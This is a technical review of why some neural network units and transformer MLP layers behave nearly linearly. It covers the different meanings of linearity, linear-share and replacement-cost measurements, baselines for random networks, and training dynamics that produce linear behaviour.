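# Neural network units that behave linearly, and what they reveal about how a network computes

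## What does it mean for a nonlinear unit to behave linearly?

The basic element of an artificial neural network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each input by a weight learned from training data, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The curve has to bend somewhere, because a network made only of linear steps can compute only linear functions. But many units in trained networks mostly receive inputs for which the curve is straight or nearly straight, and on those inputs a linear formula predicts their output well.

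This interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute. Linear functions are the easiest ones to analyse, since a single matrix and a constant describe them completely. Some researchers therefore read linear behaviour as a sign of simple internal structure. Others trace it to the statistics of the inputs, to connections that carry a signal past the units unchanged, or to tests on a narrow range of data. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "linear", which covers at least four different claims. (In all of them "linear" includes maps with a constant added, of the form Ax + b, which mathematicians call affine.)

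### From one unit to a transformer layer

A unit with inputs x, weights w and bias b computes the weighted sum z = w·x + b, called the pre-activation, and outputs f(z), where f is the activation function. The simplest common choice of f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(z) = max(0, z). Its derivative is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so its only nonlinearity is the kink at zero.

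Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoother curve than ReLU, GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Swish (also called SiLU) replaces Φ(z) with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Rossi (2026), in *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, writes ReLU, GELU and Swish as z·g(z), where z is the pre-activation and g(z) is a gate between 0 and 1. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, while the other two gates change gradually.

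Many recent language models use a gated unit with two sets of weights instead. The most common type, SwiGLU, has the output

Swish(w·x + b) × (v·x + c).

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) found that SwiGLU predicted held-out text better than ReLU or GELU at the same parameter count, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted it (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). A SwiGLU unit multiplies two functions of x, so it is close to linear only where one of them hardly varies. Even where Swish is straight, the output is a product of two linear functions of x, which is quadratic.

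Modern language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector of d numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

r′ = r + Attention(LN(r))

r″ = r′ + MLP(LN(r′))

LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately, and with ungated units it has the form

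MLP(x) = W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of W₁ holds one unit's input weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds the vector that the unit writes back, scaled by its output. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each layer has 4d of these units, or 4,096 in the medium-sized version, where d = 1,024.

Without the nonlinearity f, the layer computes W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals Ax + c, with A = W₂W₁ and c = W₂b₁ + b₂. A single d-by-d matrix and a bias vector then replace the thousands of units. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) starts from this identity and asks how much performance a trained model would lose if a linear map replaced the layer. At d = 768, the layer has about 4.7 million parameters and the linear map about 0.6 million, so the answer matters for the model's size as well as for explaining how it computes.

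### Four claims under one word

One ReLU unit and one GELU unit are enough to show how the claims differ. Because z is a linear function of x, the output is linear in x wherever it is linear in z, so the examples can use z alone.

A ReLU unit is exactly linear over a set of inputs if its pre-activation z is positive for every input in the set. Its output then equals z, and one can prove this. If z is always negative, the output is always zero, which is also linear. Units of both types are called stable. A GELU unit is never exactly linear over a range of z. Hendrycks and Gimpel write that GELU "exhibits curvature at all points", which is right except at z = ±√2, where the second derivative passes through zero. A GELU unit can still be linear within a tolerance. For positive z, *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) bounds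 the gap between GELU(z) and z by e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). At z = 3, the bound is 0.0044 and the true gap is 0.0040.

A unit can behave linearly in a statistical sense, when a straight line closely fits its output over a distribution of inputs. The same unit can fit well on one distribution and poorly on another. If the pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the best straight line explains 99.5% of the variance in a ReLU unit's output and 99.3% in a GELU unit's. The ReLU is not exactly linear on this distribution because about 2% of the inputs fall below zero, where its slope changes. With a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation, the figures drop to 37% for the ReLU and 25% for the GELU.

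A GELU unit can also look linear because its pre-activations stay close to zero, where, as Rossi notes, GELU(z) is approximately z/2 + 0.4z². If the pre-activations centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the quadratic term is tiny and a line explains nearly 99% of the output's variance. Such a narrow range doesn't make a ReLU unit look more linear, because its kink has the same shape at every scale.

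How often pre-activations reach the straight parts of the curve has to be measured. Rossi trained a small image classifier with a GELU-like function whose tails are exactly straight outside the interval from −1.25 to 1.25. About 89% of the pre-activations fell inside the curved interval, 9% in the closed tail and 2% in the open tail. This result comes from only one network, but it is a reason not to assume that units which fit a line well must have their pre-activations in the tails.

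Any smooth function is approximately linear close to a given input. The slope of GELU at z is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. At z = 1, the slope is 1.083. The tangent line with this slope predicts the output well for small changes in z, but the slope alone doesn't determine how far the prediction holds. For a whole network, the matrix of such slopes at one input is the Jacobian.

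**Linearity once the gates are held fixed.** A unit of the form z·g(z) becomes linear in z if its gate g(z) is held constant at its value for one input. At z = 1 the GELU gate is Φ(1) = 0.841, so the frozen-gate map is 0.841z. This map gives the right output at z = 1, but its slope is 0.841, while GELU's true slope there is 1.083. The difference is the zφ(z) term, which comes from the change in the gate. For ReLU the two slopes are equal away from the kink, because its gate changes only at the kink.

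The table follows both units away from z = 1.

| z | ReLU output | ReLU, tangent or frozen gate | GELU output | GELU, tangent | GELU, frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.925 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.925 | 1.683 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.159 | −1.325 | −0.841 |

At z = 1.1, the frozen-gate map's error is already more than twenty times the tangent's. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the freezing procedure to entire language models, fixing the normalisation factors and attention weights as well as the gates. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's output to about one part in a million at the chosen input, but Golden states that the match does not extend to nearby inputs.

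For an ungated MLP layer, all four claims replace the layer with a product W₂DW₁, with a different diagonal matrix D for each. With stable ReLU units, the entries of D are zeros and ones. Near a single input, they are the units' slopes at that input, and with frozen gates they are the gate values. For the fit over a distribution, *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses Stein's lemma to show that when the inputs are Gaussian, each unit's entry is its slope averaged over the data. Deleting the activation function sets every entry to 1, which generally matches none of the four. When a paper reports "the linear part" of a layer, this could therefore be any of the four matrices, and they can differ a good deal.

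Linearity here means linearity in the inputs, with the weights fixed at their trained values. The neural tangent kernel is based instead on linearity in the parameters. It uses a first-order expansion in the weights around their starting values, which can still be strongly nonlinear in the input x. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) examines the kernel's practical use.

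### Linear share and replacement cost

Two numbers summarise how well a linear map imitates a unit or a layer. The linear share is the statistician's R²:

linear share = 1 − (mean squared error of the best linear fit) / (variance of the output),

computed on data that played no part in the fit. For a layer, the errors and variances are sums over all output coordinates. "Best" needs care. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, trained a linear map by gradient descent to imitate the second MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2 and reached a linear share of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps. Solving the least-squares problem exactly gave 0.95. An unfinished fit makes a layer look far more nonlinear than it is.

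The replacement cost measures consequences. One puts the fitted map, the linear surrogate, into the running model in place of the original part and records how much the prediction loss rises:

replacement cost = loss with the surrogate − loss with the original.

Many papers report the same comparison in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss.

In Whipp's measurements, replacing a layer with a higher linear share can raise perplexity more than replacing one with a lower share. In llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU units, the first MLP layer has a linear share of 0.96, and replacing it raises perplexity by 76 points from a base of about 41. The first layer of GPT-2 has a share of 0.79, and replacing it raises perplexity by only 2.6 points from a base of about 64. The loss rises by roughly 1.0 in llama-160m and 0.04 in GPT-2.

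Linear share weights errors in each output direction by that direction's variance, while the loss depends on how later layers use that direction. For example, a layer might have two output coordinates, one with variance 99 and one with variance 1. A surrogate that gets the first exactly right and captures nothing of the second scores 0.99, but if the model's predictions depend on the second coordinate, replacing the layer with this surrogate ruins them. Real layers come close to this example. GPT-2's third MLP layer has a linear share of 0.996, but the median output coordinate, taken on its own, has a share of only 0.16, because a single direction dominates the total. Errors in early layers also reach every later layer, which is how Whipp explains the large increases in loss from replacing early layers.

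Conversely, a poor linear fit can do little damage to a network's predictions. In two layers of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the best linear map explains only 4% to 7% of the output variance, yet replacing either layer with its map adds just 3 to 5 points to a perplexity of about 20. Most of what the map misses in those layers has little effect on next-token prediction, at least while the rest of the network is intact.

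The increase in loss after linear replacement is also an imperfect measure, because it is averaged over many positions in a text. Balogh compared the losses token by token and found that the difference was close to zero for most tokens but large for a few. A nonlinearity can therefore matter a great deal in rare cases even when the average increase in loss is small.

### When linear behaviour is informative

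Neither number is enough to determine whether linearity reveals anything about how a network computes. As a working convention, the rest of this report calls linear behaviour mechanistically informative if it exceeds what the architecture and the input statistics guarantee, persists under interventions and on new inputs, and makes a correct account of the computation shorter.

A frozen-gate map is guaranteed to match the output of any network whose units have the form z·g(z), trained or random, so the match carries no information about what the network learned. A high linear share is also weak evidence of learning, since even an untrained unit has a substantial one. Comparisons between models are more informative. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, but Whipp measured linear shares of 0.95 and 0.45 in their second MLP layers. Architecture cannot explain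 that gap, though differences in the inputs that reach the two layers could.

New inputs and interventions test whether the linear description holds outside the data that produced it. For the ReLU unit with mean 2, lowering the pre-activations by 3 reduces the fit from 99.5% to 37%. Whipp's layer measurements were more stable when the text changed. Moving from Wikipedia to *Moby-Dick* or to a book of mathematical puzzles shifted the linear share of a layer by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by up to 0.20, though this is a mild test because all three sources are English prose. Belrose and Rigg ran a harsher test on a small ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits. They erased from the test images the input directions that their linear fit relied on most. Erasing four directions pushed the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%, and erasing all ten left it near chance, although a person could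 still read the digits. This showed that the network itself depends on the directions the fit had identified, which a good R² alone would not establish.

Whether a linear description shortens the account depends on how many inputs it covers. One matrix that replaces a layer on all ordinary text does shorten it, but a matrix that must be recomputed for every sentence, as with Golden's frozen-gate maps, does not by itself, though patterns common to many such matrices might. The description must also be correct. In GPT-2's third MLP layer, a rank-one map, which uses a single input direction and a single output direction, reproduces at least 90% of the total variance that the full linear fit explains, but it is wrong for most of the layer's 768 output coordinates.

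## How linear would a unit look if it had learned nothing?

Some units reach a linear share of 0.9 with random weights, so judging a measured share requires knowing the share an untrained unit would have. If the pre-activation is normally distributed, this baseline has a closed form. Normality is a reasonable starting assumption because a pre-activation adds up hundreds of inputs, and with random weights such a sum is approximately normal as long as no small group of inputs dominates.

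### The baseline for a single unit

Let the pre-activation z have mean m and standard deviation s, and let a = m/s, the distance of the mean from zero in standard deviations. The least-squares line that predicts f(z) from z has slope Cov(z, f(z))/s². Stein's lemma, which signal engineers know in a related form as Bussgang's theorem, gives the covariance for normal z:

Cov(z, f(z)) = s² · E[f′(z)].

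The best slope is therefore the average derivative. For ReLU this is Φ(a), the probability that the unit is on, and the line accounts for a variance of s²Φ(a)². The total variance follows from two integrals over positive z:

E[f(z)] = s[φ(a) + aΦ(a)]

E[f(z)²] = s²[(1 + a²)Φ(a) + aφ(a)]

When one divides the explained variance by the total, s² cancels:

linear share = Φ(a)² / {(1 + a²)Φ(a) + aφ(a) − [φ(a) + aΦ(a)]²}.

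At a = 0 this is 0.25/(0.5 − 0.159), or 73%, so an untrained ReLU unit with a centred pre-activation looks about three-quarters linear at any scale.

For GELU, the mean m and the standard deviation s matter separately. The average slope, simplified from Belrose and Rigg's closed form, is Φ(t) + mφ(t)/(1 + s²)^(3/2), where t = m/√(1 + s²). The table sets s = 1, so m = a.

| a | ReLU slope | ReLU linear share | GELU slope | GELU linear share |
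|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.023 | 9.1% | −0.025 | 8.2% |
| −1 | 0.159 | 36.8% | 0.130 | 25.3% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 73.3% | 0.500 | 72.3% |
| 1 | 0.841 | 94.2% | 0.870 | 93.8% |
| 2 | 0.977 | 99.5% | 1.025 | 99.3% |

In the top row, a ReLU unit with a = −2 outputs zero on about 98% of inputs, so it is very nearly a stable unit, yet its linear share is only 9%. The share is a ratio, and both its numerator and denominator are tiny here. The line misses about 0.005s² of the variance, compared with 0.091s² at a = 0. As a falls further, the unit approaches the constant function zero, and its linear share also approaches zero. A low share is therefore poor evidence that a rarely active unit adds much nonlinearity to the layer.

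Both activation functions split into an odd part and an even part. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and GELU(z) equals z/2 + z(Φ(z) − ½). When the pre-activation is centred, the best linear fit to both is z/2, which leaves out the even part. Near zero, GELU's even part is close to z²/√(2π), so for small s the unexplained share is about 4s²/π. The linear share drops from nearly 99% at s = 0.1 to 83% at s = 0.5 and to a minimum of about 70% between s = 1.5 and s = 2, then climbs slowly towards ReLU's 73%. An untrained GELU unit with a centred pre-activation can therefore have a linear share anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%, depending only on how large its weights and inputs are.

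The same calculation works for a fit on the full input vector x. If x is normal with covariance Σ, then Cov(x, f(z)) = E[f′(z)]·Σw. The regression multiplies this by Σ⁻¹, so the fitted coefficients are E[f′(z)]·w, the unit's weight vector times its average slope. Belrose and Rigg state the lemma with a plain expectation in place of the covariance, which requires centred inputs. Their formulas also cover quadratic fits, without sampling data.

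### Adding up many units

A layer's output is a weighted sum of unit outputs, and the linear share of a sum can differ a lot from the shares of its terms. Each unit's output is a constant plus its best linear fit plus a remainder, and for normally distributed inputs the remainder is uncorrelated with every input coordinate. So the layer's linear share depends on how the units' fits add up and how their remainders add up.

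Combining two units can give a linear share of either 100% or zero. When z is centred, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) each have a linear share of 73%. Their difference is z, which is fully linear, and their sum is |z|, which has no linear share.

In larger layers, the linear fits often reinforce each other more than the remainders do. Suppose a layer adds the outputs of 100 ReLU units with equal weights, and their pre-activations are centred, have equal variance and correlate at 0.1 in every pair. The linear fits also correlate at 0.1, but the remainders, each |z|/2, correlate at only 0.009, because the correlation between absolute values is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation between pre-activations. The sum has a linear share of 94%. Adding more units raises the share towards a limit of 97%, which it cannot exceed because the weak correlations between remainders also add up. If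 the output weights instead have random signs, neither the fits nor the remainders reinforce each other on average, and the average share stays near 73%.

The reverse also happens with random input weights. With d independent normal inputs and 4d ReLU units, pairs of pre-activations are negatively correlated as often as positively, so the linear fits don't reinforce each other when added with equal weights. The remainders do, because a longer input vector tends to raise every |z| at once. The linear share of the sum is therefore only about 38%. A transformer's normalisation step removes this shared remainder by holding the vector's length nearly constant, but other shared remainders can take its place, so a layer's share can't be worked out from its units' shares alone.

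### A linear map plus noise

Theorists reached a stronger version of the same decomposition by studying random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with random, fixed first-layer weights and a trained second layer. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, compare the output of each random unit with the surrogate

μ₀ + μ₁z + μ₂ε,

where ε is fresh normal noise, independent of the input and across units. With z standard normal, the constants are μ₀ = E[f(z)], μ₁ = E[z·f(z)] and μ₂² = E[f(z)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². The linear share of the surrogate is μ₁²/(μ₁² + μ₂²). For ReLU the constants are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.301, which gives the 73% of the table again. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function, the share is 93%.

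Hu and Lu prove that a network trained on the real features and one trained on the surrogate have the same training and test errors in the limit where the numbers of inputs, units and training examples grow in fixed proportion. In that limit, the second layer gains no more from the nonlinear remainders than it would from random numbers. The proof assumes normal inputs and weights, a smooth convex loss and an odd activation function. ReLU isn't odd, so they offer only a simulation for it, in which the errors from the real features and the surrogate were already very close with 200 inputs and 600 examples.

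The claim concerns aggregate errors. The remainders act as noise only in aggregate, because each one is a fixed number for a given input. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) points out that normal pre-activations don't make the unit outputs normal. Weighted sums of many outputs can still become normal. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) uses an earlier theorem that a fixed number of such sums, together with a projection of the input, become jointly normal in the limit. Later work extended the equivalence to deep networks with random weights, according to *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression* (2023). *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) cites several papers that conjecture the equivalence for inputs that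 vary more in some directions than in others.

The equivalence can fail when there are many more units. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the number of units and the number of examples grow with the square of the input dimension, and train the network on a target that depends on a single direction in the input. The failure is easy to see in a simplified version of their setting, where the features are all quadratic functions of the input. If the target is a quadratic function of one projection G, the fitted predictor contains a multiple of G² − 1 plus approximately normal noise. The G² − 1 term is far from normal, and it carries the information needed to predict the target.

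The surrogate's predictions remain accurate when training and testing both use squared error, because they then depend only on means and covariances. They fail if either uses another loss, such as the hinge loss or the misclassification rate. Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping the few non-normal components tied to the target and treating everything else as normal. The original surrogate still works when the target spreads over many directions with random coefficients.

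None of these theorems covers a trained layer, because its weights depend on the data. Wen and colleagues do cite numerical studies in which normal surrogates predict errors accurately even for features taken from trained networks and for real data. But a surrogate with the right error rate can still be wrong about what the layer does with a particular input. The result is most useful here as a baseline. A wide random layer is expected to have a substantial linear part plus a remainder that looks like noise, so finding this pattern in a trained layer does not by itself show that training produced it.

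### The nonlinearity coefficient

The linear share of a whole untrained network is harder to derive, but a related quantity has simple rules for deep networks. The nonlinearity coefficient appeared in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2018), and Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, develops it at length. For a network f with Jacobian J(x), it is

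NLC = √( E[Tr(J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ)] / Tr(Cov f(x)) ),

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. The numerator is the variance the output would have if one extended the tangent map at a typical input over the whole data distribution. The denominator is the variance the output really has. For a linear network the two agree and the coefficient is 1. A network that bends up and down has steep local slopes that cancel over longer distances, so the numerator exceeds the denominator.

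For normal inputs, Philipp proves that the coefficient is at least 1, with equality only for linear functions, and that it is tied to the linear share:

NLC² = 1 + (1 − linear share) × (NLC_r² − 1).

NLC_r, the NLC of what remains after the best linear fit, is never below √2, so the linear share is at least 2 − NLC². A network with an NLC of 1.1 therefore has a linear share of at least 79%. A centred ReLU has an NLC of 1.21 and a GELU with s = 1 has 1.15, so GELU is more linear by this measure, although its linear share is slightly lower. NLC depends on derivatives, so ReLU's abrupt kink raises it more than GELU's gentle bend does.

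In wide networks with random weights, the coefficients of successive activation steps multiply, so ten steps at 1.1 each have a combined coefficient of 2.6. When a skip connection lets the signal bypass a step, the combined squared coefficient is instead the average of the two paths' squared coefficients, weighted by the variance each path contributes. If the bypass carries 90% of the variance and a ReLU path carries 10%, the combined coefficient is √(0.9 + 0.1 × 1.467), or 1.02. A network with strong skip connections is therefore nearly linear from input to output before training.

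All of this needs only the architecture and random starting weights. Philipp used the starting coefficient to predict which networks would train well, and found that only those with a value between 1 and 5 reached the best test errors, though many in that range did not.

Philipp's theory also corrects a simplification in the single-unit baseline. In a wide random network, each unit's pre-activation is normally distributed across inputs, but its mean varies from unit to unit, also following a normal distribution. In a ReLU network with centred, uncorrelated inputs and no biases, every unit in the first hidden layer has a = 0. But ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inputs to the next layer have positive means, which random weights turn into a different offset for each unit. The recursion gives a standard deviation of a across units of about 0.68 in the second hidden layer and 0.99 in the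 third. By the third layer, about 16% of the units have a above 1, and hence a linear share above 94%, without any training, so one should expect to find some highly linear units in a deep layer by chance.

### Controls on real inputs

Real pre-activations may not be normally distributed, and the shape of their distribution changes the baseline. For a ReLU unit with any symmetric distribution centred on zero, the linear share is 1/(2 − r), where r = (E|z|)²/E[z²]. The share is 73% for a normal distribution (r = 2/π), 80% for a uniform distribution and 67% for the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution. If z takes only two values, the share is 100%, because a straight line can pass through any two points. The table would give 73% for all four distributions, because each has a = 0.

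Non-normal inputs also break the rule that the best fit on x uses only the unit's own direction w. If some other input coordinate tracks |z|, a regression on the full input vector will use it to predict the part of the output that a line in z misses. This correlation in the data raises the measured share even though the unit's activation function is just as curved as before. Belrose and Rigg handle one common departure from normality by modelling the inputs as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class of image. For distributions that such a mixture doesn't fit well, they recommend starting from the closed-form answer and refining it on samples.

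A random-weight control deals with the problem more directly. One replaces the input weights and biases of one layer in a trained model with random values, feeds the layer the same inputs as before, and fits the linear map again. The comparison depends on how the random units are scaled. Random units with a standard initialisation show what the layer would do without any training of its own. Alternatively, one can rescale each random unit and set its bias so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the trained unit it replaces. Any remaining difference in linear share must then come from the direction of the trained weights. Randomising all the earlier layers too would change the inputs, and would test the architecture as a whole. Randomising only the second layers of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, with their inputs unchanged, could help show how much of the gap Whipp measured comes from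 the inputs.

Philipp measured the nonlinearity coefficient of image classifiers and other small networks with random weights, and found that its value on real datasets was very close to its value on Gaussian inputs. This supports the Gaussian baseline for untrained networks of the kinds tested, which were fully connected and convolutional. The baseline is harder to justify for a transformer's residual stream, where a few directions can carry most of the variance.

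After training, the formula for random weights usually overestimated the coefficient, even though the estimate had barely changed in most networks. The estimate depends on the sizes of the weights and biases, so the drop in the coefficient must come from how training arranged the weights. In Belrose and Rigg's digit classifier, the variance that a linear fit left unexplained fell during the first few hundred training steps, then began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. Training can evidently make a network either more or less linear than it was at the start.

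## How does training produce units that behave linearly?

Belrose and Rigg's digit classifier became more linear early in training. Other networks also learn something close to a linear function first. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, some with proofs and others based on experiments or conjecture. The explanations also differ in what they treat as linear. In some, each unit stays on a straight part of its activation function, while in others every unit is nonlinear but the nonlinearities cancel when the units' outputs are added.

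### Small initial weights

Tanh and sigmoid (the logistic function) are nearly straight around zero. For small z,

tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3

sigmoid(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48.

Neither function has a quadratic term in its expansion around zero, so both are closer to linear there than GELU is. For normally distributed pre-activations with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, a linear fit leaves less than 0.01% of the variance in a tanh unit's output unexplained, compared with about 1% for GELU.

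When all pre-activations are this small, the network computes nearly the same function as a linear network and has nearly the same gradients. Gradient descent therefore starts by fitting whatever part of the task a linear function can capture. The activation function's curvature starts to matter once the weights grow enough to push pre-activations out of the function's nearly straight range.

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) gives an exact solution for the training of a single linear layer. Apart from a term for label noise, the error in the weight for each principal direction of the inputs shrinks as e^(−λt/τ), where λ is the variance of the inputs along that direction, t is training time, and τ depends on the learning rate. A direction with ten times the variance takes a tenth of the time to learn, and the weight for a direction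 with no variance keeps its initial value.

Width can prolong the linear phase. Suppose m tanh units contribute equally to a linear function with slope 1, and each unit's input weight equals its output weight. The product of each unit's two weights is then 1/m, so each weight is 1/√m. With 10,000 units, each weight is 0.01, so inputs with unit variance give pre-activations of about 0.01. The network can therefore learn the whole linear function while every unit stays in the range where tanh is nearly linear.

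An experiment by Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, fits this account. They trained two-layer networks of 10,000 units from very small random weights. The five inputs were normally distributed, and the target was a linear function of them plus noise with variance 0.09. With 500 training examples, the ReLU network fitted the noise in its training labels exactly, but the GELU network did not. Boursier and Flammarion believe this is because GELU is close to linear around the origin, but did not test that separately. Theory predicts that an infinitely wide GELU network would fit the noise once training converges, so near-linearity may only delay the fit.

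For standard architectures, the evidence concerns the network's output. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) tested convolutional networks on images and multilayer perceptrons on other tasks. It defines the first phase of training as the steps until the network's output carries as much information about the labels as a linear classifier's does. In its experiments, linear learning dominated this phase. It also describes a null model that replaces the linear classifier with a random one equally informative about the labels, which helps rule out the possibility that any equally good classifier would account for the network's early progress.

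The kink at zero in a ReLU has the same shape at every scale, so small weights can't explain early linear learning in ReLU networks. The linearity must come from something else.

### Units that cancel each other's bends

The difference ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so two bent units can add up to a straight line. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, prove a general version of this for two-layer ReLU networks without biases. The only odd functions that such networks can represent, meaning functions with f(−x) = −f(x), are linear ones. The proof uses the split ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. If unit j has input weights w_j and output weight a_j, then

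f(x) = Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x) = ½ Σ a_j (w_j·x) + ½ Σ a_j |w_j·x|.

The first sum is odd and the second is even. A function splits into an odd and an even part in only one way, so if f is odd, the second sum must be zero for every x. Then f(x) = ½(Σ a_j w_j)·x, which is linear. The argument holds for any number of units and any weights.

One can check for exact cancellation by looking at the weights. The term |w·x| has a crease along the plane w·x = 0. Other units can cancel this crease exactly only if they have creases in the same place, which requires their weights to point in the same direction as w or in the opposite direction.

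The theorem fails once the units have biases. With a single input x, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is odd, but it is flat between −1 and 1 and sloped outside. A third layer also breaks the theorem, as Zhang and colleagues show with the function

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(−x₂)).

The function g is odd and equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1). A linear function with these values would equal 1 at (1, 1), but g equals 0 there.

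Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network without biases trains exactly like a linear one if the inputs x and −x are equally common and the target is odd. Centred normal inputs with a linear target, for example, meet these conditions. A ReLU unit's weights change only in response to inputs that turn it on, which all lie on one side of a plane. Under these conditions, the input covariance and the correlation between input and target are the same on that side as over all the data. So as long as the network's output is linear, each unit receives half the gradient that a linear unit would.

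The proof assumes a special starting point, at which the input weights of unit j are a_j r, with the same unit vector r for all units, and the positive and negative output weights have equal total squares. Let z = r·x. A unit with positive a_j then contributes a_j² ReLU(z), and one with negative a_j contributes −a_j² ReLU(−z). If S is the sum of a_j² over either group, the output is

S·[ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)] = S·z.

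The network therefore starts with a large cancelling pair, and training preserves it. At every moment, the network computes the same function as a linear network that trains twice as fast and has weights smaller by a factor of √2. With squared error, both networks converge to the least-squares predictor.

Real networks start from random weights, but Zhang and colleagues show that if these weights are small, they approach the assumed arrangement early in training. In their simulations, the weights stayed within 0.3% of the theory's prediction. *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks* (Hajjar and Chizat, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for infinitely wide networks with an odd target.

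If the target is odd but not linear, the network still learns a linear function and doesn't reduce the remaining error. Researchers can cause this by accident when they add an example (−x, −y) to the training set for every example (x, y), as in some theoretical work. Zhang and colleagues point out that the added examples can make a network fail at a nonlinear task it might otherwise have learned.

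On less symmetric data, groups of units can train like separate linear networks. In one experiment, a ReLU network learned a four-point version of XOR, a standard nonlinear task, and its loss curve overlapped with that of four linear networks, each trained on one of the points. Although its groups of units trained like linear networks, the ReLU network as a whole still learned a nonlinear function.

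Zhang and colleagues base a conjecture about deeper networks without biases on simulations with symmetric inputs and a linear target. In these simulations, the weights between hidden layers became approximately non-negative. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, the later pre-activations could not be negative, and the later ReLUs passed them on unchanged. This agrees with the rule in *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) that a ReLU unit after the first layer is linear if its weights and bias are non-negative. But such a unit is linear only in its own inputs. In the conjectured arrangement, each later unit is still a multiple of ReLU(z) or ReLU(−z) as a function of the network's input, and the output becomes linear only when the last layer subtracts one group from the other.

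ReLU networks can behave linearly early in training even when they have biases. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports experiments in which such networks closely followed linear models at this stage, including on image classification. On nonlinear problems, the match was temporary.

### Convergence to the least-squares predictor

The proof of exact equivalence needs perfectly symmetric data, which a finite sample with noisy labels almost never provides. Boursier and Flammarion prove a related result for noisy samples. Their labels follow y = β·x + noise, with symmetric inputs in d dimensions, and the network again has two layers and no biases. If the number of examples n exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, training from small weights converges with high probability to

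h(x) = ReLU(β₊·x) − ReLU(−β₋·x).

Here β₊ is the least-squares fit to the examples with β·x ≥ 0, and β₋ is the fit to the rest. Both vectors estimate β, so they are nearly equal and h is nearly linear. This holds for any width, even when the network has enough units to fit the noise exactly.

The explanation lies in the first phase of training. While the weights are tiny, their directions change much faster than their lengths. A unit with input weights w turns towards or away from the vector

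D(w) = (1/n) × (sum of y·x over the examples with w·x > 0),

depending on the sign of its output weight. With few examples there can be many directions in which units settle. If the n inputs are mutually perpendicular, the number of such directions grows like 2ⁿ. With many examples, D(w) comes close to its expected value and only two directions remain, roughly β and −β.

Units with positive output weights collect around β, and those with negative output weights collect around −β. Each group then grows like a single unit until it reaches the least-squares fit on its half of the data. By then, the units point in too few directions to fit the noise.

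The proof assumes that no input is nearly perpendicular to β, which rules out normally distributed inputs, and that the output weights start at least twice as large as the input weights. Both assumptions are artificial, and Boursier and Flammarion dropped them in their ReLU experiment, which used 10,000 units and five-dimensional inputs. They counted a unit as aligned if the cosine between its weights and the least-squares direction was above 0.9 in absolute value. With 500 examples, 31% of the units were aligned, and with 5,000, 91% were. At about 3,000 examples, the network stopped fitting the noise exactly.

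With ten inputs, that point moved to about 10,000 examples, and the network came close to the least-squares predictor only at around 80,000. With growth this steep, it is doubtful that this route matters for layers with hundreds of inputs, since d³ alone is about 450 million for d = 768. However, Boursier and Flammarion note that similar thresholds seem to occur at smaller sample sizes in more complex problems, such as training image generators.

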